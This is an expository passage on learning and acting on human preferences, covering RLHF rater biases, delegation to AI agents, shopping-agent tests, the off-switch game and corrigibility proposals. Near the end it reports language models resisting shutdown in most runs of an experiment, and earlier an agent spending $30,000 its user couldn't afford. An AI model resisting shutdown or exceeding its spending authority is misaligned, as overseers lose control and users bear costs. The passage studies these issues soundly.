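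In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) adjust β for each label. A language model reads the question, the answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability that the choice reflects a known bias, such as the fallacy about Linda the bank teller. The higher this probability, the closer to zero the researchers set β. The estimate depends on which answer the rater chose, so a rater who avoids the fallacy keeps a high β.

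Suppose three raters choose an answer that commits the fallacy and one chooses the correct answer. With a β of 1 for all four, the correct answer's fitted score is 1.1 points lower than the other's. With a β of 0.1 for the three and 0.9 for the fourth, the correct answer's score is 1.7 points higher. A rater with a β close to zero is about equally likely to choose either answer, regardless of which is better, so that rater's choice has little influence on the scores.

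Horter and colleagues tested this on questions about 29 biases, using simulated raters who chose the biased answer in a set proportion of cases. Before training, a small language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. The next table shows its accuracy after training.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with adjusted β |
| --- | --- | --- |
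| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method works only for biases that the judge can detect. For the 21 biases on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, adjusting β raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points. For the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's verdicts where it was systematically wrong.

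Real raters may be harder to correct than simulated ones, because their mistakes don't come from a list and many of their preferences have no correct answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They argue that their method applies only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational. But a judge could easily mistake an unusual value for a bias. If a tenant always takes the cheaper flat and stands by that rule, lowering β for those choices would remove some of the best evidence of what the tenant wants.

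### Estimating which raters to trust

Researchers also commonly give each rater a separate β, according to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In *Relatively Rational*, Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024) estimated raters' βs together with the items' utilities, which they assumed were the same for all raters. Their method finds only the ratios between βs, for instance that one rater's is twice another's. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that labels can't determine the βs' overall scale because they depend only on β times the difference in utility.

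*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) also allows negative βs, for workers who tend to pick the worse item. This brings back the problem of the tenant who seemed to want high rents, so researchers need another assumption, such as that most workers choose sensibly.

Huang and colleagues describe each rater in more detail. They assume that every pair of answers has a true preference, which may be a tie, and estimate how often each rater reports each verdict when a given verdict is true. The method starts with rough estimates of the raters' reliability and uses them to infer the true preferences. It then uses those preferences to update the reliability estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. In training, pairs on which reliable raters agree get more weight.

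The researchers tried this adjustment with two small language models, three training methods and two collections of labels, and measured each combination in three ways, which gave 36 results. The adjustment improved 32 of them, many by only a point or two. With direct preference optimisation on MultiPref, one model's win rate on a set of difficult questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while the other's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

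Giving each rater their own β would not fix the three-answer example, where the ranking is wrong even if all the raters are equally reliable. Assuming one true preference per pair is also risky, because it makes a rater with unusual tastes look careless. On MultiPref, the method of Huang and colleagues raised the share of pairs classed as ties from 12% to 29%, and it leaves ties out of training. Some of the discarded pairs may be ones on which people want different things.

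### When raters want different things

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which each rater has their own utilities but developers pool the labels and fit a single score to each answer. Suppose raters compare an answer that recommends flat A with one that recommends flat B. For 70% of them, B is better by 100 euros a month. For the other 30%, who perhaps can't manage a long commute, A is better by 300 euros a month. β is 0.02 per euro for everyone.

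The larger group chooses B 88% of the time and the smaller group almost never does, so B wins about 62% of all comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled labels would put B ahead by 24 euros, but averaged over all raters, A is better by 20 euros. The pooled score is wrong because a label shows which flat a rater prefers but gives little information about how strongly. Someone who prefers A by 300 euros chooses it nearly every time, as would someone who prefers it by 3,000.

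Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, cite proofs that this problem is general. However many labels developers collect, the pooled scores rank options by how often they win against the others (the Borda count), not by average utility. The researchers also cite a lower bound on the worst-case loss that grows roughly in proportion to β when β is large. Sharper choices can therefore make the pooled ranking worse, because they reveal even less about how strongly people prefer one option to another.

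Their method uses response times to recover the average preference. It gives more weight to labels that raters chose quickly, so that people with strong preferences have more influence. It works even if raters are anonymous and give only one label each. The researchers tested it on 98 people's choices between money now and more money later, and compared the results with the average of preferences estimated separately for each person. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the standard method levelled off at about 0.994 and theirs reached about 0.998. The improvement was larger in their simulations. They note that the usual datasets of labels for language models don't yet record response times.

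The method assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before they choose. If the people who can't manage a long commute read both answers more carefully because the choice matters so much to them, they will respond slowly, and the method will underestimate how strongly they feel.

An assistant with one principal needs to know which kind of tenant it is serving, so even a perfect average across tenants is the wrong target. If it recommends B to everyone, 30% of tenants lose 300 euros a month, and if it recommends A to everyone, the other 70% lose 100 euros.

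Sun and colleagues argue that labels alone can't adapt a reward model to a new person in this way, but their proof covers a simplified model that predicts the next choice from a fixed kind of weighted sum of earlier ones. That limit doesn't apply to fitting a Bradley–Terry model directly to one person's choices. If the tenant's β is known to be 0.02 and there is no default, about 16 well-chosen comparisons between flats whose travel times differ by 25 minutes would estimate the tenant's trade-off rate with a standard error of 1 euro a minute. Learning one person's taste in a language model's answers would take many more comparisons, because two answers can differ in accuracy, tone, length and much else.

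## Telling an AI agent what one wants

A tenant with an AI agent can skip the comparisons and say what they want. How well this works depends on how much of what they care about is in the instruction. Economists call the difficulty of having someone else act on one's behalf a principal–agent problem, and they usually trace it to the agent's own interests, such as a letting agent's commission. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) study a version in which the AI agent has no competing interests but the principal can't put all their preferences into words.

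### What an instruction leaves out

Their example is a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller wanted to avoid but never ruled out. Suppose the cheapest ticket costs 900 euros and includes a 20-hour wait, while the next one costs 960 euros and includes a 3-hour wait. If the traveller values an hour at 15 euros, as the tenant does, the extra 17 hours are worth 255 euros, so the agent saves 60 euros on the ticket but leaves the traveller 195 euros worse off overall.

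Taken literally, "cheapest" means that the user would pay nothing to save time. Leaving money out of an instruction has the opposite effect if the agent assumes the user doesn't care about money, because it will then pay anything to reach the goal. CBS News, in *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, retells a New York Times story about Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco start-up, who told an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It got him one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. The founder of Tasklet, which makes the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. They can also arise when a prompt has no conflict but gives a goal and doesn't mention price.

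People have good reasons for leaving things out of their requests. Nobody can list every feature that would make a flight unacceptable, and a human travel agent doesn't need such a list to know that few people want to spend 20 hours in an airport. A travel agent would ask about other trade-offs because people differ so much on them. If Simon was right, the traveller may not have settled some of these before seeing the options.

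### How shopping agents fill the gaps

An AI agent with an incomplete instruction can guess the rest or ask. In *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), Reuters reporters gave Meta's agent Muse 200 dollars to buy gifts for five invented relatives. To stay within the total, Muse guessed a limit of 60 dollars for athletic shoes, and then suggested only Skechers. It offered Nike and Adidas after the reporters raised the limit, although both brands sell plenty of shoes for less than 60 dollars. Muse asked for approval before it bought anything, but a person shown the Skechers would not have known what the agent had left out.

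In November 2026 the payments company Visa published a test of how well AI agents ask customers what they want. It gave 22 models from 12 laboratories three attempts at each of 15 shopping tasks. In one task, a customer wants a new television and mentions a brand a relative recommended, but says nothing about budget, video formats or gaming. To pass, a model had to uncover every requirement in the task and then buy a suitable product, or buy nothing if none was suitable.

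The models passed about 57% of the runs, ranging from 29% for the worst model to 82% for the best. The five models that uncovered the most hidden requirements passed about 70%, compared with 44% for the five that uncovered the fewest. That comparison is partly circular, because a model that missed a requirement could not pass.

The models' inconsistency is more worrying. A model passed all three attempts at a task in only about a third of cases. The overall pass rate implies that in at least another third, the model passed some attempts and failed others, so a customer who makes the same request twice may get a good purchase and then a bad one. In just over half of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, the model bought something. Some of those purchases may have suited the customer by luck, since a model also failed if it bought without finding out enough.

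An AI agent can have the information it needs about what a customer wants and still fail to use it. *EComAgentBench* (2026) tested seven models on 662 shopping tasks in which the agent could read a profile of the customer and ask questions. On average, the models were right 51.8% of the time when the request implied at most one requirement without stating it, and 27.2% of the time when it implied three or more. Adding requirements that the customer stated outright did not have this effect. Almost every model read the profile, and models that asked questions early did no better on the implied requirements, so the failures came mostly from not using the information.

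### State or show

The principal could also let the agent see past choices, which replaces stated preferences with revealed ones. Ellis and Huang compared the two in an experiment with 267 American adults in early 2026. (Another 29 people finished, but the researchers dropped six whose instructions were useless, such as "select A", and 23 who had pasted text into them.)

Each person first made 13 choices between two lotteries. Two were easy, because one lottery was plainly better or paid much more on average. Five were hard, with similar average payoffs and often many outcomes. The other six tested for reversals like the ones Allais described. People then spent at least a minute writing a prompt for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. Finally, they made 13 new choices, most of them slightly altered versions of the first 13. They did not know that the researchers would compare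 these choices with the agents' predictions. Each person's bonus came from one lottery that they or an agent had picked, so they had a reason to write a useful prompt.

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, to predict the new choices from different kinds of information.

| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 65% |
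| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The prompt the person wrote | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

An agent does better when it is given a person's past choices than when it is given a prompt the person wrote, and the difference is statistically reliable but small. Out of 13 new choices, the agent given past choices got 9.6 right on average, and the agent given the prompt got 9.2. The prompt closed two thirds of the gap between having no information about the person and getting all 13 choices right.

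Choices look more useful when we count how few are needed. Two hard choices, or two of the Allais type, predicted as well as the whole prompt. Two easy ones did not, presumably because almost everyone answers an easy question the same way. Likewise, an assistant would learn more by showing the tenant flats A and B than by showing two flats where one is both cheaper and closer to work. The ranking of A and B depends on whether the tenant would pay more than 8 euros for each minute saved on the commute.

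Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard economic model, which estimated each person's aversion to risk from the same 13 choices. The model predicted 75% of the new choices and the agent, Claude, predicted 74%, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Why the prompts fell short

People could look at their 13 choices while they wrote, so they had the same material as Claude. Claude's prompts still predicted better, which suggests that the information can be put into words but that people struggle to do so. Claude's prompts were also much longer, averaging 1,546 characters against 239 for people's. The words "highest" and "chance" were five times as common in people's prompts as in Claude's, while "expected" and "value" were seven times as common in Claude's.

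The rest of the evidence for this explanation is weaker. People whose prompts resembled Claude's tended to have a smaller gap between the two agents, but the resemblance accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the gap. When the researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, choices again predicted better than people's prompts, but prompts that GPT-5.4 wrote from the choices were only 71% accurate, no better than people's own. With Claude's prompts, GPT-5.4 reached 74%. Writing a good description of someone's preferences is evidently hard for some language models too.

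The averages also hide large differences between people. Choices worked better for 46% of people, prompts worked better for 28%, and the two agents scored the same for the rest. Choices had the biggest advantage among people who made Allais-type reversals. In one pair, for example, people could take a sure prize or an 80% chance of a larger one. A related pair divided both chances by four, to 25% and 20%. As in Allais's problem, people often take the safer option in one pair and the riskier one in the other. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four such reversals in each person, and three quarters of the people made at least one.

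For people who never switched, each agent predicted 77% to 78% of choices. The researchers' estimates imply that for people who switched all four times, the agent given a prompt predicted about 61% and the agent given earlier choices about 68%. One possible reason is that someone who follows expected utility theory only has to convey how they value money, while someone who departs from it also has to convey how they weigh chances. Careless choosing would also produce switches and make people harder to predict by any method, but it doesn't easily explain why accuracy fell more with the prompts.

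### Choosing between the two agents

Each person also decided which of the two agents would choose for them in one set of lotteries. Excluding people for whom the agents did equally well, 56% picked the better one, which is not distinguishable from chance. But 82% picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so they weren't choosing at random; their expectations were wrong. Those who picked the prompt-based agent thought it would do better, when on average it did worse, and those who picked the choice-based agent greatly overestimated the difference.

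The 56% figure may slightly overstate how confused people were, because with only 13 choices to predict, luck often decides which agent does better for a particular person. Even so, an assistant shouldn't rely on its principal to know whether telling or showing works better. It could check by holding back a few of the tenant's past choices and seeing which source predicts them better.

If the assistant uses both sources, it needs a rule for when they conflict. The two agents disagreed on about a quarter of the lotteries. When Ellis and Huang gave a single agent both the prompt and the choices, Claude followed the prompt in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang attribute the difference to how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models. Whatever the cause, how much a person's words count can depend on which company's model they use, and few people would think to ask about this.

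### What a match does and doesn't measure

The experiment covers only choices under risk, and lotteries have just two kinds of feature, amounts and probabilities, while a flat has dozens. The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones, which probably favoured the agent that saw old choices. A tenant who moves to a city without trains might do better giving an agent an instruction such as "I want to be home by six" than a list of flats they once chose near railway stations. People also had little at stake in the experiment, and someone looking for a home for a year might write more than 239 characters.

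The scoring treats the second set of choices as the truth about what people want. Suppose someone writes "pick whatever pays most on average" but, when tired, keeps picking the lottery with the largest top prize. An agent that learned this habit from earlier choices would score well for repeating it, while one that followed the instruction would lose points, even though the instruction may be closer to the person's deliberative preference. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that present bias, or a wish to make a good impression, could make people's words differ from their choices and leave it unclear which is right.

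### Some people give better instructions

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra examined how much people vary in their ability to instruct an AI agent. Participants in an experimental marketplace wrote instructions for agents that negotiated for them as buyers and sellers, and the researchers compared the results with those of people negotiating directly. The agents' outcomes were at least as spread out as the human negotiators', although agents might have been expected to even out differences in bargaining skill.

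The researchers then paired each agent with different opponents and found that its results depended systematically on who had written its instructions. The writers' gender and personality explained a substantial part of the variation, even though the agents had no information about either. Sometimes the effect was the reverse of the one in human negotiations. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's aims "machine fluency", and warn that it could become a new source of inequality.

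Ellis and Huang's results are consistent with this, since the gap between prompts and choices was smaller among people who were more patient and more comfortable with AI. Two tenants with the same trade-off rate may therefore end up in different flats because one writes better prompts. An assistant should not assume that a tenant who gives a vague instruction has only weak preferences.

### What language models assume about people

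When neither the instruction nor past choices settle a question, the agent relies on what it has learned about people in general, which serves as an implicit human model. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tried to uncover it in five large language models from 2024.

Researchers asked language models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems, each with two gambles, and compared the predictions with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with people's actual choices. Those choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisy, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When the researchers told GPT-4o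 to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had done.

In a second task, the models had to infer preferences from choices. Someone who takes one sweet over two others probably likes it more than someone who had no other option. Psychologists had asked people to rank 47 such choices by how strongly each showed a liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs, and both were close to the ranking of a model that assumes people choose rationally, with some noise. People also seem to think others are more rational than they really are. This could make an assistant seem more perceptive than it is, because it explains a person's behaviour as a human onlooker would but can still be wrong about what the person will do next.

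In the first task, "rational" means only choosing the option with the higher expected value. A person who prefers a certain 5 dollars to an even chance of 11 dollars breaks this rule, but is being cautious rather than foolish. So part of the difference between the models and people is ordinary dislike of risk.

An agent that overlooked this could still draw false conclusions. Suppose a tenant pays 540 euros for a refundable ticket when the non-refundable one costs 500. If the agent assumes that the tenant minimises average cost, it will infer that the tenant has at least a 7% chance of cancelling. The agent might then avoid booking anything else for those dates, even though the tenant intends to go and paid extra only because they hate losing money.

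### Newer models and their own tastes

The models that Liu and colleagues tested are now old. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted lottery choices as well as a standard economic model did once it had examples from the same person, so the bias matters less when an agent has such examples. Several studies from 2026 instead examine how newer models choose when the decision is their own. This matters for delegation because an agent may fill a gap in an instruction using its own way of choosing.

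Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models many experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but often gave the rational answer in tasks about beliefs. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) likewise found that most of the models it tested had attitudes to risk and probability comparable to people's, though some were much more decisive about losses than about gains.

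Shopping agents often have to weigh price against quality. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products in 140,000 trials. Some prompts included a cue that suggested a treat, such as having recently earned a small reward, while others included a cue that suggested a routine purchase. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version after a treat cue. People's choices shift in the same direction.

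According to the theory the researchers were testing, people shift because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price, which changes their trade-off rate. In the ten models where the researchers could measure the effect, only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. In 12%, the model gave more weight to price and less to quality. Larger models and models that reasoned step by step were not reliably less sensitive to the cues. The researchers did not ask people the same questions, so the comparison between models and people depends on the theory and on earlier studies of shoppers.

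When a request contained only "I need" and the name of the product, the models' choices were much closer to those they made for a treat than to those they made for a routine purchase. A principal who asks only for a chef's knife may therefore get an expensive one. Adding that they have had a hard week makes this more likely, even if they didn't mean it as a reason to spend more.

An agent with an accurate picture of the typical person could still misjudge its principal, just as the average Dutch commuter was a poor guide to the tenant. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) compared language models' answers to two survey questions about consumer spending with people's answers. Most of the language models failed to reproduce how widely people's answers varied. The best decision models, which are more specialised, came closer to the full spread,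 though they were not systematically better than language models at giving the most common answer. An agent that expects everyone to be close to typical will be slow to recognise an unusual principal.

### Predicting a choice without explaining it

Another remedy is to train a language model on what people do in experiments instead of relying on what it learns about this from books and websites. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this with *Centaur*, which they presented as a foundation model of human cognition, meaning one general model for many kinds of task. Its training data, Psych-101, come from a broad range of psychology experiments.

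Critics accept that Centaur predicts behaviour well but deny that it explains behaviour. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought, and that the same approach could fit almost any data with regular patterns, including data that have nothing to do with people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that if the only test is matching people's answers, a system that doesn't think as people do can score as well as one that does.

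The dispute matters because an assistant needs to know which of its principal's choices are mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that even a complete record of behaviour isn't enough to determine this. Suppose a model like Centaur correctly predicts that the tenant, with a noon deadline, will compare only the rents and sign for flat B. The assistant could use this prediction either to have the lease for B ready by half past eleven or to put the two travel times at the top of the screen.

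## Proposals a person can judge, and when to defer

Putting the two travel times at the top of the screen leaves the decision to the tenant. An assistant can also leave the decision to the person by proposing something, such as a flat, a new budget or a code change, which they can accept or reject. Judging one proposal is easier than describing everything one wants, but it still takes time and attention, and people sometimes judge wrongly.

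### Good proposals that people refuse

In the model of Zhu and colleagues, where the default towards rejection is stronger for bigger changes, the probability that a person accepts a proposal is

σ(β[gain − ρg(d)]),

where σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The gain is how much better the proposal is than the current state, judged by the person's own values. The distance d is how much the proposal would change, the function g turns distance into difficulty of checking, and ρ is how heavily that difficulty weighs with this person.

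Suppose an assistant finds five changes to the tenant's household contracts, each worth 40 euros a month. Let β be 0.02 per euro, ρ be 10 euros and g(d) be the square of the number of changes. Proposed as a package, the five changes gain 200 euros but carry a burden of 250, so the tenant accepts them 27% of the time. A single change gains 40 euros with a burden of 10, and the tenant accepts it 65% of the time. Proposing the changes one by one gains 129 euros a month on average, compared with 54 for the package. An observer who ignored the burden would conclude from the 27% acceptance rate that the package made the tenant 50 euros a month worse off.

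The advice to split the package depends on the burden growing with the square of the number of changes. If the burden grew in proportion to the number of changes, the package's burden would be only 50 euros and the tenant would accept it 95% of the time. Zhu and colleagues chose the exact curve themselves, though they cite studies in which programmers struggled with AI suggestions that were too complex. They also expect the right measure of distance to differ between tasks. Splitting also fails when the changes help only if made together. For example, a tenant who sells the car before moving near a station has no way to get to work.

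### What a refusal reveals

A person may refuse a proposal because it is poor or because it is hard to check. To learn how much the difficulty of checking affects someone's decisions, an assistant has to make proposals that are neither trivial nor hopeless. In an illustration by Zhu and colleagues, β is 1, ρ is 0.5, and a proposal at distance t has a gain of t and a difficulty of t². The last column of the table gives the Fisher information, which measures how much the assistant can learn about ρ from one reply. Here it equals t⁴ times the probability of acceptance times the probability of rejection.

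| Distance | Gain | Burden | Chance of acceptance | Average gain | Information about ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 50% | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 0.55 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8.0 | 2% | 0.07 | 4.5 |

The person is most likely to accept a proposal at distance 1, but a proposal at distance 2 brings the largest average gain, and one near distance 3 is the most informative. At distance 1, someone with a ρ of 0.4 accepts 65% of the time and someone with a ρ of 0.6 accepts 60% of the time, so a reply hardly distinguishes them. At distance 3, they accept 35% and 8% of the time, and one reply gives about as much information as 50 replies at distance 1. Zhu and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the most informative distance is always one at which the person will probably refuse. The proof assumes that the gain is known.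 An assistant that is also unsure of the gain can't tell from one refusal whether it misjudged the gain or ρ.

An assistant that aims for acceptance will therefore make timid proposals. Benavoli and colleagues call this the "corporate" strategy, because it leads to many rounds of messages and most companies charge for AI by use. Under their "collaborative" strategy, the assistant looks for the best option that the person can recognise as better. In their model, where people make only random errors, an assistant that knows what an error-prone person wants makes the same proposal under either strategy. When distant proposals are harder to check, the assistant in the table proposes an option at distance 1 under the corporate strategy and at distance 2 under the collaborative one.

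### A planner tested on simulated people

Zhu and colleagues built a planner that looks two proposals ahead and works out what it would learn from each possible reply and what it would propose next. They tested it only on simulated people who followed the acceptance formula exactly. In the first task, a short corridor split into four branches, and the assistant had five proposals to get the person to the end of their preferred branch, which it did not know at the start.

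| Assistant, when checking is hard | Reached the preferred end |
| --- | --- |
| Proposes whatever looks most valuable | 0% |
| Looks one proposal ahead, learns about the person | 21.5% |
| The planner | 51.5% |
| Looks two ahead, ignores what replies will teach | 76.5% |
| Looks two ahead, already knows the person | 99% |

The assistant that looked one step ahead kept proposing the far end of a branch, and people accepted at most 7% of its first four proposals. The planner proposed closer points, but a simpler version of the planner, which updated its beliefs after real replies without anticipating them, did much better. Zhu and colleagues explain that ordinary proposals in this task already revealed a lot about the person. When checking was easier, the planner had no advantage over the better of the assistants that looked one step ahead.

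The researchers designed a second task to reward anticipation. The assistant had two proposals and could use the first on a low-value option that probably only people with one of two preferences would accept. The planner did this every time and succeeded in 81.5% of cases, compared with 55.5% for the simpler version. Together, the results support accounting for how hard a proposal is to check more than they support planning proposals as tests of the person's preferences. The simulations also included no penalty for making someone read a proposal they then refuse, beyond the loss of one allowed turn, whereas a real tenant might stop reading after the second unwelcome plan.

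### The off-switch game

So far the assistant has always waited for a reply. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a system would choose to wait. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows what the action is worth to them. Switching off is worth zero.

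Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 on average. A person who never errs allows the action only when it is good, so deferring to them yields 0.6 × 10, or 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to such a person is never worse than acting or switching off, and that it is strictly better whenever the action might be either good or bad. Deferring helps because the person's decision gives the robot information it lacks. A switch that went off at random would provide no such information, so waiting for it would never beat the better of acting and switching off.

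Now suppose the person errs with probability e. They allow a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring yields 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. Deferring beats acting only when e is below 0.4. If a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, and the robot thinks the action is probably good, it should defer when the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. The next table keeps the gain at 10 and varies the other values.

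| Chance the action is good | Loss if it is bad | Acting yields | Deferring yields | Deferring wins while e is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 10 | 2.0 | 6 − 10e | 40% |
| 90% | 10 | 8.0 | 9 − 10e | 10% |
| 90% | 50 | 4.0 | 9 − 14e | 36% |
| 60% | 1 | 5.6 | 6 − 6.4e | 6% |

A confident robot should still consult a fairly unreliable person when a mistake would be serious, as in the third row. The last row could describe a hotel booking that the tenant can cancel for a small fee, so the assistant can reasonably book before asking.

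A robot that is certain of an action's value gains nothing by deferring to a person, and does worse if the person might make a mistake. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. Making robots as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that is uncertain about everything is of little use. The researchers found that uncertainty reduces a robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

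The value of e is an estimate. If people choose by the Boltzmann rule, an e of 0.4 in the first row corresponds to a β of about 0.04, so a robot that underestimates β will overestimate e and stop asking too soon. If it estimates e at 0.45, deferring seems to yield 1.5 points, half a point less than acting. But if e is actually 0.1, deferring would yield 5 points, three more than acting. The robot should therefore defer if it sees more than about one chance in seven that e is 0.1. That much doubt will often be justified, because hidden defaults and unread listings can make sensible people look careless.

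Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the error rate differ between good and bad actions, which makes it possible to analyse approval by habit. Someone who says yes to everything lets both good and bad actions through, so deferring to them yields 6 − 4, or 2, the same as the robot would get by acting alone. Their approval only adds delay, though a record of it would look like supervision.

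### When the assistant knows something the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and found that a helpful system may do best by not waiting for the person's decision, even when the person reasons perfectly. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The code is equally likely to suit the old or the new version of the person's operating system. Only the assistant knows which code it has, and only the person knows which version they run.

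| Person's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person can decide only by which version their own system runs. They should refuse if it is the old version and accept if it is the new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-version code without asking, since at worst it fails harmlessly, and asks only about new-version code, which could crash the computer.

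If the assistant could tell the person which code it has, the person would accept exactly the matching cases and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues proved that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make the decision with no loss. Partial messages are less dependable, and can even make it best for the assistant to defer less often. In practice an assistant can rarely pass on everything, because the person would have to read it. A tenant asked to approve a 30-page lease is like the person who can't see the code. The assistant can give them something they can judge by telling them, "The notice period is three months, and you wanted one month."

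### Does deferring require a different kind of utility?

Benavoli and colleagues argue that a safe assistant needs uncertainty about what the person wants, room for incomplete preferences, and non-Archimedean utilities. Utilities are non-Archimedean when no quantity of one good can make up for the loss of another. Ordinary numbers are Archimedean because enough copies of any positive number, however small, will exceed any other number. Non-Archimedean utilities can be written as lists and compared like words in a dictionary, with the second entry mattering only when the first entries are equal.

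They argue for uncertainty by extending the off-switch game to a system that learns from a person's comparisons. In 1,000 simulated cases, a system that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. Systems that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, and rough methods of tracking it led to much the same decisions as the most exact one. But uncertainty is necessary only if the system's sole reason to defer is that deferring raises expected utility. A designer can also require the system to ask before it signs anything.

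A tenant with incomplete preferences may toss a coin between flats they can't rank. A system that mistakes this for carelessness may stop consulting the tenant about other choices, which the tenant can judge well. Letting the tenant answer "neither" prevents this misreading, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will defer. Benavoli and colleagues find that when the person is error-prone and the system is uncertain, whether the system defers still depends on the case.

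The argument for non-Archimedean utilities concerns the instruction to shut down. Suppose obeying it is worth 25 points and each completed task is worth 10. The system then does better by disobeying if that lets it finish three tasks. Raising the 25 only increases the number of tasks needed to outweigh obedience. If obedience is worth infinity, the system can't compare tasks, since infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 5. Writing utility as a list, with obedience compared first and tasks second, avoids both problems.

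However, a finite penalty is enough if the value of the tasks has a ceiling. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a system separate scores for deferring, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The task score is bounded, and the weights are finite but far enough apart that no success at the task can compensate for failing to defer. Even an endless series of tasks can have a ceiling. If the system can gain at most 20 points a month by disobeying and counts each month's gain 1% less than the previous month's, the total can't exceed 2,000, so a penalty of 2,001 is always enough. Non-Archimedean utilities are therefore not the only way to guarantee obedience, but they have the advantage that nobody has to get the ceiling right.

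They also work badly when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with "do not kill" at the top of its list might refuse to drive anywhere, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear. But a system that put obedience first would also have to refuse any task, however useful, that made it even slightly more likely to miss the instruction.

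Part of their motivation is an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who warned 13 language models that requesting the next maths problem would shut them down. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs, but that a request to comply cut this to 2% or less in two of them. Resistance in the third, Grok 4, fell to 2% only when it was told that shutting down took priority over every other instruction. In a follow-up by a team at Google DeepMind, explaining how to comply eliminated resistance in three leading models. Ordinary instructions therefore removed most or all of the resistance in these models, but nothing was at stake in the task, and a 2% rate of resistance still doesn't guarantee compliance.

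Nayebi's system is guaranteed to wait for the person, however often they err. With an e of 0.45 in the first row of the off-switch table, waiting loses half a point per decision. Nayebi's proof that people benefit overall assumes an overseer who always switches the system off when that looks better. For a tenant's assistant, "stop" and "don't sign" are good candidates for absolute priority because they are clear and obeying them rarely does much harm. A rule that the assistant must ask permission for every purchase is not a good candidate, because the tenant has limited attention.

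### What a question is worth

The original result about deferring holds only if the person's reply carries no penalty. Benavoli and colleagues add a penalty for each message and find that a system with no uncertainty will then never ask, even if the person is perfectly rational. They suggest that people who value their supervisory role should not penalise messages. But reading a message takes time whether or not it is penalised, so the assistant has to ask only when the answer could change what it does.

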